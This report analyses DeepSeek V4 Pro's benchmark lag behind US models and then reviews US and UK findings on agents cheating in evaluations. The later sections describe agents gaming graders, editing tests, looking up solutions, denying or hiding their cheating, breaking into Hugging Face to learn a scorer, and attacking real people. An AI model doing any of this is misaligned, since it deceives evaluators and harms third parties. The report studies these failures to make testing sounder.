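| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | +5 |
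| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | +2 |
| Overall score | All | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 | −199 |

CAISI built PortBench and keeps it secret. In each task, an agent has to rewrite a command-line tool, a program that people run by typing commands, in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its "semi-private" tasks are unpublished, but a few outsiders may have seen them.

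CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI took from a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. V4 Pro attempted only some of them, and CAISI used its scoring model to estimate how V4 Pro would have done on the rest.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware rather than DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek never received the secret tasks. Developers of closed models do receive the tasks when CAISI tests their models. Any exposure during testing would therefore have favoured the American models, though nobody has reported that a developer trained on these tasks.

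### Putting every model on one scale

CAISI doesn't get its eight months by averaging the percentages in the table. It adapts item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, where it estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

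*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability.

The formula makes models easy to compare because a task's difficulty cancels out. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ), so the ratio of two models' odds on the same task is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). CAISI converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10 and a 200-point lead by about 3.

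Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, which makes its odds of solving a task 3.14 times as high. Suppose Opus solves a task 60% of the time, so its odds are 1.5. V4 Pro's odds are then 1.5 ÷ 3.14, or about 0.48, so it would solve the task about 32% of the time. GPT-5.5, which is 261 points above Opus, would solve it about 87% of the time.

This calculation works for a single task but not for the average score on a whole test. Suppose Opus solves 95% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 25% of those in the hard half, for an average of 60%. V4 Pro, with the same 199-point deficit, would solve 86% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 48%. On PortBench, Opus scored 60% and V4 Pro scored 44%, which is roughly what the scale predicts.

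This may also explain why CAISI's overall scale puts Opus ahead of V4 Pro by a factor of three in the odds, even though Opus leads by at most a factor of two on five tests and trails on the other four. The seven benchmarks that CAISI used in the fit but left out of the table may contribute too, but outsiders cannot tell how much because CAISI's report contains no task-by-task results.

The method also assumes that each model has a single ability, so its estimate averages over differences between tests. V4 Pro, for example, beats Opus on all three mathematics tests but trails it badly on PortBench. The method also counts memorised answers as skill, so if V4 Pro had seen a task before and solved it, the fit would raise its estimated ability. PortBench fits the method awkwardly because it awards continuous scores, while the formula only handles success or failure. CAISI doesn't explain how it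 dealt with this.

### Where the eight months come from

V4 Pro's overall score is close to that of GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher. The frontier rose by about 58 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate, so random error matters much less than the choice of tests.

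The older tests alone would make V4 Pro look better than GPT-5. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025, gave GPT-5's scores on four tests that CAISI used again in May. GPT-5 scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 86.9% on GPQA, 91.8% on SMT 2025 and 91.9% on OTIS-AIME-2025. V4 Pro scored between 3 and 11 points higher on each. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, but if they were similar, GPT-5 must have done better on some of the other tests for the two models to tie. The May table does not include GPT-5, so readers can't see which tests those were.

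The size of Opus's lead over V4 Pro also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weighted all subjects equally, and all tests equally within each subject. In the published table, cyber and abstract reasoning have one test each, so CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics tests would count for a fifteenth. Opus leads by an average of 7.7 percentage points with those weights, and by 4.8 if all nine tests count equally. The seven unlisted benchmarks probably change these weights.

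Equal weighting by subject is sensible, since three similar contests would otherwise outweigh a whole subject. But it makes V4 Pro's deficit depend heavily on a few tests.

### Leakage, difficulty or set-up

If leaked answers had raised V4 Pro's public scores, it should fall further behind on tests it could not have seen, and it does. It trails Opus by 16 and 17 points on the held-out tests, but by only 1 point on the public GPQA-Diamond and 5 on the public SWE-bench Verified. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern across open-weight models, which were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

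However, V4 Pro is also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from existing challenges. A model that had memorised public test material should have done relatively well there. This evidence is weaker than it looks because CAISI estimated part of the score, assuming that its scoring model was correct.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is more informative. CAISI needed an American model for a cost comparison, so it ruled out models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. If leaks had inflated V4 Pro's public scores more than GPT-5.4 mini's, V4 Pro should have lost to it on PortBench, but V4 Pro scored 3 points higher.

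Leaked test tasks could have helped V4 Pro and Opus equally. OpenAI found earlier in 2026 that every leading model it questioned had seen some of SWE-bench Verified, a test that also has many faulty tasks. If leaks raised both models' public scores by about the same amount, they cannot explain why V4 Pro trails Opus by more on held-out tests than on public ones.

Leaks would have to be large to produce the pattern alone. If V4 Pro's real deficit on SWE-bench Verified were 14 points, as on the cyber test, its true score would be 65%, not 74%. If a share *c* of the tasks leaks, a true score *p* rises by *c*(1 − *p*), so *c* would be 0.09 ÷ 0.35, or about 26% of the tasks, in addition to any that had leaked to Opus.

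Differences in difficulty can produce the same pattern without any leak. Suppose Opus and V4 Pro both always solve the same 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Opus solves 30% of the rest, for a score of 79%. With its 199-point deficit, V4 Pro would solve 12% of the rest and score 74%. CAISI reported these same two scores. V4 Pro is furthest behind on the three tests where Opus scores lowest, as one would expect if the easier tests are too saturated to show the gap.

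Difficulty doesn't explain everything either. Opus scored only 72% on FrontierScience, which left plenty of room for a gap, yet V4 Pro beat it by 2 points. V4 Pro may be better at science and mathematics than at working as an agent, though the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't fit that description.

CAISI's set-up may have hurt V4 Pro as well. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test and 80.6% in DeepSeek's, while Opus scored 79% and 80.8%, so V4 Pro lost about 5 points more than Opus. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suggests that its prompts, scaffold and token budget are responsible. If V4 Pro also lost 5 points more than Opus on PortBench because of the set-up, that would explain about a third of its 16-point deficit there.

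V4 Pro's public and held-out scores seem to differ more because of the choice and difficulty of the tests than because of contamination, but the scores don't rule out a modest leak. A cleaner check would compare V4 Pro's scores on the public and semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, which are more alike than any two tests in CAISI's table. CAISI could also estimate each model's ability twice, once from public tests and once from held-out tests, and see whether V4 Pro's two estimates differ by more than other models' do.

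Even that would not show that PortBench is free of contamination, although CAISI describes it as uncontaminated. If its tools are existing open-source programs, someone may already have rewritten them in another programming language and put them online. A model trained on that version could reproduce it without having been trained on the test itself.

### Fixing the suite in advance

A tester who chooses benchmarks after seeing the scores can greatly change the gap between two models. V4 Pro beats Opus by an average of 2.5 points on the three mathematics tests and FrontierScience, but trails it by an average of almost 16 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. DeepSeek makes no such statement about the benchmarks in its report.

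CAISI's commitment rules out picking tests after the fact, but it doesn't make the original selection neutral. CAISI compared earlier DeepSeek models with American ones in a September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST's announcement of that report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, noted that the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. A tester who knew this could fill a suite with such tasks before committing to it. There are good reasons to include them anyway, since governments care about hacking and writing software is a major use of these models as agents.

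CAISI also changed its suite between evaluations. The suite it used for Kimi K2 Thinking in December had eight benchmarks, including two cyber tests, CVE-Bench and Cybench, that don't appear in the table from May. The scoring model can link the two suites if enough models have been tested on both, much as UK AISI uses anchor tasks. But outsiders cannot tell whether "pre-committed" refers to the nine tests in the table or to all 16 used to fit the scoring model.

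One of CAISI's charts places the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models", so CAISI selected the second group by result. The full table includes the tests on which V4 Pro did well, and the eight-month figure uses the whole suite. But a reader who saw only the chart would overestimate the difference between public and held-out tests.

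A tester could make such a commitment checkable by publishing the list of benchmarks and their weights before testing a model. For secret tasks, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the task files that would change if anyone altered them. An auditor with access to the tasks could later confirm that the tester had not swapped any.

### Tests that only one government can run

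The harshest reading of the result is that the US government found American models ahead on tests that only it can run. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

CAISI's mandate gives critics some grounds. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and it must also assess the state of international competition in AI. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The size of the gap also matters for policy. Before CAISI had published anything on V4 Pro, McGuire argued that the model showed American export controls were working.

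Bias could enter even if nobody invented a score, because a tester who investigates every strange result from one model and ignores the other's will find more of the first model's faults. CAISI says it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its configuration. That is a good check for question answering, but GPQA-Diamond doesn't involve an agent, and two of V4 Pro's largest deficits are on agent tests. SWE-bench Verified would have been the more relevant check, and CAISI's score on it was more than 6 points lower than DeepSeek's.

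Some of CAISI's findings favour DeepSeek. It reported V4 Pro's wins in mathematics, and it found that the model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025, it had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

Critics also questioned whether the gap is growing. Brand and Lambert (2026), in the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarised CAISI's result as a lag that widens over time. The Decoder read the result the same way, and contrasted it with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American lead tends to be about eight months, so the widening comes from its chart. The analysis of 17 benchmarks gives some support to a widening gap, since it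 found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1.

Better documentation would resolve more of these doubts than another index could. CAISI disclosed much about V4 Pro's evaluation, including the hardware, agent, token budgets and scoring formula, but it described PortBench only briefly. It did not say how many tasks the test has, which languages it covers or how it awards partial credit, and it published no error bars for individual tests. Readers therefore cannot work out how much of the 16-point gap might be due to chance.

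CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench and, "in the near future", a fuller account of its scoring method. It appears to have published neither by December 2026. The joint report on Kimi K3, last updated in August, refers readers to CAISI's earlier reports for the method. CAISI relied on the method even more heavily in the Kimi K3 report, estimating the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. NIST's AI 800-3 explains a related family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of test questions, but it is a general paper, not the promised account.

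NIST itself advises that evaluators who cannot share transcripts, for instance because a benchmark is not public, can share other details of their methods to build confidence. It could easily start by publishing a sample task from PortBench. A task about rewriting a command-line tool would not help anyone with a weapon, so the only drawback of publishing it would be one fewer held-out task.

DeepSeek later paid Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, to evaluate an updated version of the model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in November. Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that they agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. CAISI took no money from DeepSeek, but it answers to a government that wants American models to win. Outsiders cannot check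 the tasks in either evaluation. Concordia AI's report concerns risk, so it doesn't settle how many months V4 Pro is behind.

### Why the UK found a smaller gap

In July UK AISI found that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on AISI's 70 short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. AISI notes that Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it came out, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

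| Estimate | Tests | Comparison | Lag of V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own | Reasoning benchmarks | Slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| UK, short tasks | 70 secret cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK, long task | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
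| US | Five subjects, public and held-out tests | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Both UK results come from secret tests but differ by at least two months, so secrecy alone doesn't determine how far behind V4 Pro appears. Task length and difficulty matter more. Most of the 70 short tasks are too easy to separate strong models, while CAISI chose difficult challenges for CTF-Archive-Diamond. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges, but says V4 Pro's results on the other ranges were broadly similar.

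The UK's five-month figure covers only hacking, while CAISI's eight-month figure averages five subjects. CAISI's table does not give a lag for cyber alone. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5.4 mini and 14 points below Opus 4.6, but the table includes no older model to match it with.

The testers also gave the model different chances to succeed. For its cyber test and PortBench, CAISI set a budget of 1 million "weighted" tokens, which isn't directly comparable to the usual cap of 2.5 million ordinary tokens at the UK's AISI. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved working out what a program does without its source code, and AISI got round this by trying again. CAISI's report doesn't mention refusals. If V4 Pro refused some of CAISI's challenges and CAISI counted the refusals as failures, the cyber score would understate what the model can do.

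Measuring a lag in months adds some error, because leading developers release models every few months and a tester looking for the closest match has to pick one of those dates. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a small change in V4 Pro's score could move the UK's estimate from five months to two.

Both governments limited the models' tokens rather than their cost. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. One attempt with Opus therefore cost as much as about 70 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. At equal cost, V4 Pro would probably look less than five months behind on the short tasks, where a failed attempt costs little. On The Last Ones, extra attempts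 would help V4 Pro only if some got much further than its average attempt.

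## Answers found during the test: US and UK reviews of agent transcripts

If leaked test material inflated DeepSeek V4 Pro's public scores, the leak happened before CAISI ran the test. An agent can also find an answer or fool the automatic scoring during a test, and secrecy only partly prevents this. CAISI searched its old transcripts for such cases in late 2025, and UK AISI published a similar review in July 2026.

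### Two ways to pass without the skill

CAISI calls a run cheating when the agent solves the task in a way that stops the result from measuring what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or knew it was doing anything wrong. According to CAISI's *Background*, only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a score.

In solution contamination, the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug that has already been fixed can sometimes look up the fix, which a programmer dealing with the bug for the first time could not do. This can happen even if the task is newer than the model and so could not have been in its training data.

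In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. For example, a tester may want code repaired, but the scoring program checks only whether certain tests pass, and some bad repairs pass them. The agent doesn't need to know the answer, so secrecy offers little protection.

### CAISI's search

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave them to three language models. Each model received a transcript, its original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. The model then rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and cited the supporting messages. CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5, and its staff checked every successful cheat before counting it.

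The intended solutions mattered because a capture-the-flag task can hide its string in many places, and the reviewers kept mistaking legitimate solutions for shortcuts. CAISI also started with reviewers that flagged too many cases, because its staff could discard false alarms but would never see a case the reviewers had missed.

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results for CAISI, gave these rates:

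| Test | What the agents did | Type | Runs solved by cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public capture-the-flag tasks | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

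The rates are minimums because the reviewers may have missed cases, and they combine results from models that behaved differently. CAISI names five models that each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. OpenAI's o3 accounted for both cases of looking up later code. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini accounted for all five false repairs, or 1% of o4-mini's runs.

Cheating on this scale barely changes a score. Even if o4-mini would have failed all five tasks without cheating, cheating raised its score by only one percentage point. The comparison between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 was based on gaps of up to 17 points.

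### Why the partly private test had the highest rate

In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known software flaw and prove it by causing a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. CAISI's internal version combines some of the public tasks with private ones, yet its rate of successful cheating was 16 times Cybench's.

The scoring program checked only for the effect, so the agents didn't need a leaked answer, and several models found other ways to cause it. With just 15 tasks, each faulty one matters a lot to the overall result. At least three tasks had loopholes that more than one model used. If every task had the same number of runs, those three made up a fifth of all runs, and cheating in about a quarter of them would be enough to produce the 4.8%.

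CAISI doesn't say whether the faulty tasks were public or private, so 4.8% can't be taken as the rate for private tasks. A scoring fault can still substantially inflate results in a small suite. If a model scored 24% on such a test and 4.8 points came from cheating, a fifth of its passes would be false.

CVE-Bench's developers found loopholes in their public test and released a corrected version, which CAISI said it was adopting. Nobody outside CAISI can find and fix loopholes in its private tasks.

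### UK AISI's five models

UK AISI looked for cheating in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. A language model read each transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and marked any run that contained an attempt to cheat. UK AISI compared the model's verdicts with cases people had found by hand to estimate how many the model missed.

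All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, confirms that each model had 475 runs, which would fit five attempts at each of the 95 tasks the suite had in April.

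The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The true margin is smaller, though, because repeated runs of one task are not independent. The gaps between neighbours in the ranking could easily be due to chance.

UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and suggested that training methods matter more. CAISI cites an experiment that did find a link. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common tests that no one could solve honestly, and the more capable models generally cheated more. Five models from two developers are too few to settle the question.

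When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. Testers therefore need a record of the agent's actions as well as its own account of them.

### Why the two sets of rates don't compare

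UK AISI counted every run in which the agent tried to cheat, successfully or not, while CAISI counted only runs in which cheating produced a pass. UK AISI's higher rates (at least 7.8%, against at most 4.8% for CAISI) therefore don't show that its tests had a worse problem.

On Cybench, every model that CAISI checked for guessing tried at least once to guess a flag instead of solving the task, and some did so in most of their attempts. No guess succeeded, so guessing contributes nothing to the 0.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests that would judge their repairs, but this did not affect their scores because the scoring program restores the tests first.

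The two reviews can't be compared directly because UK AISI doesn't report in how many runs a model got a flag by cheating. It says only that staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, they caught every successful cheat. The reviews also covered different models and tasks. CAISI used old runs of models no newer than GPT-5, mostly on public tasks, while UK AISI tested models from 2026 on its own suite.

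The same model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan put the same model's rate at 4.1%, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A cheating rate depends on how many opportunities to cheat the test offers and on what its author counts as cheating.

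### What to do with a run that cheated

A tester that finds cheating has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 are honest passes, 38 are honest failures and 12 involve cheating. Its score is 50% if the tester counts the 12 as failures, 57% if the tester excludes them and 62% if the tester counts them as passes.

Counting the 12 tasks as failures could understate the agent's ability, because it might have solved some of them honestly. Dropping those runs makes the test easier if agents cheat mostly on hard tasks. Counting them as passes gives the agent credit for cheating.

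How cheating is scored can greatly change a time horizon estimate. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual method. The estimate was 71 hours when it excluded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

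The usual rule guards against inflated scores, so when it errs, the score is too low. In a government test of hacking ability, that error is dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The Decoder described this at the time as an attempt to get a test's solution. But in August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked the site mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

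If METR is right, the incident was closer to grader gaming than to solution contamination, and keeping the answers offline would not have removed the incentive to game the grader. Scoring that is hard to fool and a test environment the agents cannot leave would help more.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review is the only remedy that can reveal a loophole nobody expected. But a round of agent tests at UK AISI produces thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Language models can do the first reading, but when cheating is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. CAISI found seven successful cheats in its 2,490 SWE-bench runs. If its reviewers had wrongly flagged just 1% of the other runs, staff would have had to clear about 25 false alarms to find those seven.

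The reviewers work best when they have the intended solution, so a tester that uses a closed model to review transcripts from a secret suite sends the model's developer both the task and the answer. The tester can avoid this by running open-weight reviewers on its own machines, though they may be worse reviewers.

UK AISI warns that checking transcripts delays its results, and that developers' faster releases may leave too little time for it. The two governments now share some of the work. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* announced a joint paper with UK AISI and others on how to build such reviews, with examples in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs. Outsiders can inspect the method without seeing a secret task, but they can't check what reviewers find with it.

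Public transcripts let a test's users check whether agents found answers during the test. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find information about later fixes in the code's version history, they reviewed the logs on the test's public leaderboard to see which results this had affected.

### Cutting off the internet

Blocking the internet stops an agent from looking up answers. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In cyber tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites.

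Cutting off internet access also changes what the test measures. CAISI had seen agents use the internet legitimately to install packages, read documentation and consult a database of factorised numbers for code-breaking tasks. Real attackers can do the same, so an offline score may understate what a model could do for them. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of preventing cheating. The testing company Scale AI found that models did about 15% worse when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many test answers, but some of that drop may have come from losing useful material on the same site.

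Testers also have to use the same settings to get comparable scores. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' transcripts, because the test's documentation didn't clearly specify whether to allow access.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers the July 2026 runs in which its agents targeted real people. In the report, the institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the agents' internet access as models improved. Its staff must now justify that access each time.

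Agents can find answers even in an offline test. CAISI's agents once found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left accessible to them.

### Clearer rules and solvable tasks

Some of the behaviour that CAISI caught broke no rule. Its instructions for Cybench did not forbid agents to look up walkthroughs, and its instructions for CVE-Bench did not require them to use the specified flaw. Other rules were too broad. CAISI had told agents not to look up any further information about a flaw, although it considered it reasonable for them to download the software's source code, as human researchers do. The new rules allow agents to use the source code, ban published analyses of the flaw, and warn agents that they will fail if they cause the effect without using the specified flaw.

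Clearer rules also made the reviewers more accurate. But a rule that the tester doesn't enforce puts models that follow it at a disadvantage, so CAISI recommends pairing rules with transcript review or an automatic judge that fails any run breaking them.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety say that telling a model to do its own work sometimes curbs cheating. But when UK AISI reconstructed its own July incident with Mythos 5, it repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. UK AISI corrected the model's facts but did not forbid the attacks, so the result doesn't prove that a plain ban would fail, though it suggests that testers shouldn't rely on wording alone.

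Testers can also make sure that each task has a solution. The most persistent cheating in UK AISI's July review came from a task that its staff had made impossible by misconfiguring it. Misconfigured instructions also contributed when its agents targeted real people later that month. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat before the Hugging Face break-in had usually received impossible tasks by mistake. To check in advance that every task is solvable, someone has to solve each one by the intended route, which is slow when a task takes an expert 20 hours.

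### Tasks with no solution online

Agents in UK AISI's tests searched the internet for solutions, but a search is unlikely to find one if the tester built the task from scratch and never published it.

Original tasks take a lot of work to build, and models can solve them on first use. UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it called its hardest cyber test. The test was solved the first time UK AISI used it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, the latter in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* in December 2026.

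A new task also comes with a new scoring program that no agent has yet tried to fool. CAISI found the loopholes in its CVE-Bench tasks only after several models had exploited them.

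## Secret tasks on a developer's servers: no-logging agreements and secure enclaves

UK AISI built its Zero Energy network in secret, but could test OpenAI's models on it only through OpenAI's servers. A developer's servers receive everything its closed model reads, which for an agent includes each command it tries and each reply from the systems it attacks. When an agent succeeds, the developer's servers have therefore received a worked solution, even if the tester never sends the answer key.

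Testing each new closed model exposes the secret tasks again. Suppose each test carries a 1% chance that the tasks end up in training data. After 40 tests, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A leak at one company would raise only that company's later scores.

CAISI avoided this with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro by hosting it itself, but with closed models testers have mostly relied on promises.

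### Promises that nobody can check

In 2024, AISI asked companies for "non-logging guarantees". It also wanted a version of each model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, a way to train the model further, and the results of the company's own tests. AISI wanted all this without revealing its full method.

Little is public about what developers have agreed to since. The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Neither government appears to have published the text of any agreement, so outsiders can't tell how long a developer may keep test data or who in the company may read it. The clearest public statement comes from Google DeepMind, where Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*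 that contracts and zero-logging arrangements have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. This is the industry's own account of its practices, and it appears in a post introducing a stronger safeguard.

Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention". Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say it is unclear whether outside testers get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps its promise. An honest developer could also break it by accident, for example if a system that detects abuse saves copies of suspicious prompts, and questions about weapons and hacking are the most likely to look suspicious.

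Developers may also want logs to check that testers stay within agreed limits. UK AISI's agents attacked real people and organisations in July 2026, and a developer without logs could not investigate such an incident itself.

Some test authors limit the damage by keeping two hidden sets. The ARC Prize Foundation tests closed models on its semi-private puzzles, because testing these models sends the puzzles to developers' servers. It did not test OpenAI's o3 on its fully private puzzles. The drawback is that closed models, which are usually the strongest, are never tested on the best-protected tasks.

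### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside testing needs to protect both sides, and that most proposals protect only the developer. In their definition, P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to hide, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs. P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is the information that the model's owner needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M.

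P_M clearly overlaps with R_E, because developers want to hide a model's parameters, design and training data, and evaluators can find weaknesses more efficiently if they have them. The overlap between P_E and R_M is less obvious, because a developer has no direct need to read the tasks. It needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreement and storing sensitive material safely, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the evaluator. A developer that could get this assurance another way would have less reason to see the tasks.

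Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show why testers hide their methods as well as their questions. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

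Voluntary testing gives evaluators little power to demand privacy, since a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written legal duty could reverse the imbalance and put the security of the models at risk. They discuss three remedies: a neutral intermediary, cryptography and special hardware. The table sets these beside the two arrangements that need no new institution or technology:

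| Arrangement | Who could read the tasks | Who could copy the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers and a no-logging promise | Tester and developer | Developer | Nobody can verify the promise |
| Neutral intermediary | Tester and intermediary | Developer and perhaps intermediary | Both sides have to trust the intermediary |
| Cryptographic proof that the developer kept no log | Tester, and developer during the test | Developer | Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on one in 2025 |
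| Secure enclave | Tester | Developer | Both sides have to trust the chip makers and the software |
| Tester receives the parameters | Tester | Developer and tester | Developers rarely agree |

Using an intermediary requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control. For weapons questions, the intermediary's staff would also need security clearance.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed use them to protect the developer, and assume that the developer can see the whole audit. Proving that a server kept no log is harder, because a server can copy a question without changing the model's answer.

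Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing only a model's internal numbers for each question. This would work badly for secret tests because the answers would still be in plain text, and a developer could probably recover a question by asking the model to repeat it.

### How a secure enclave works

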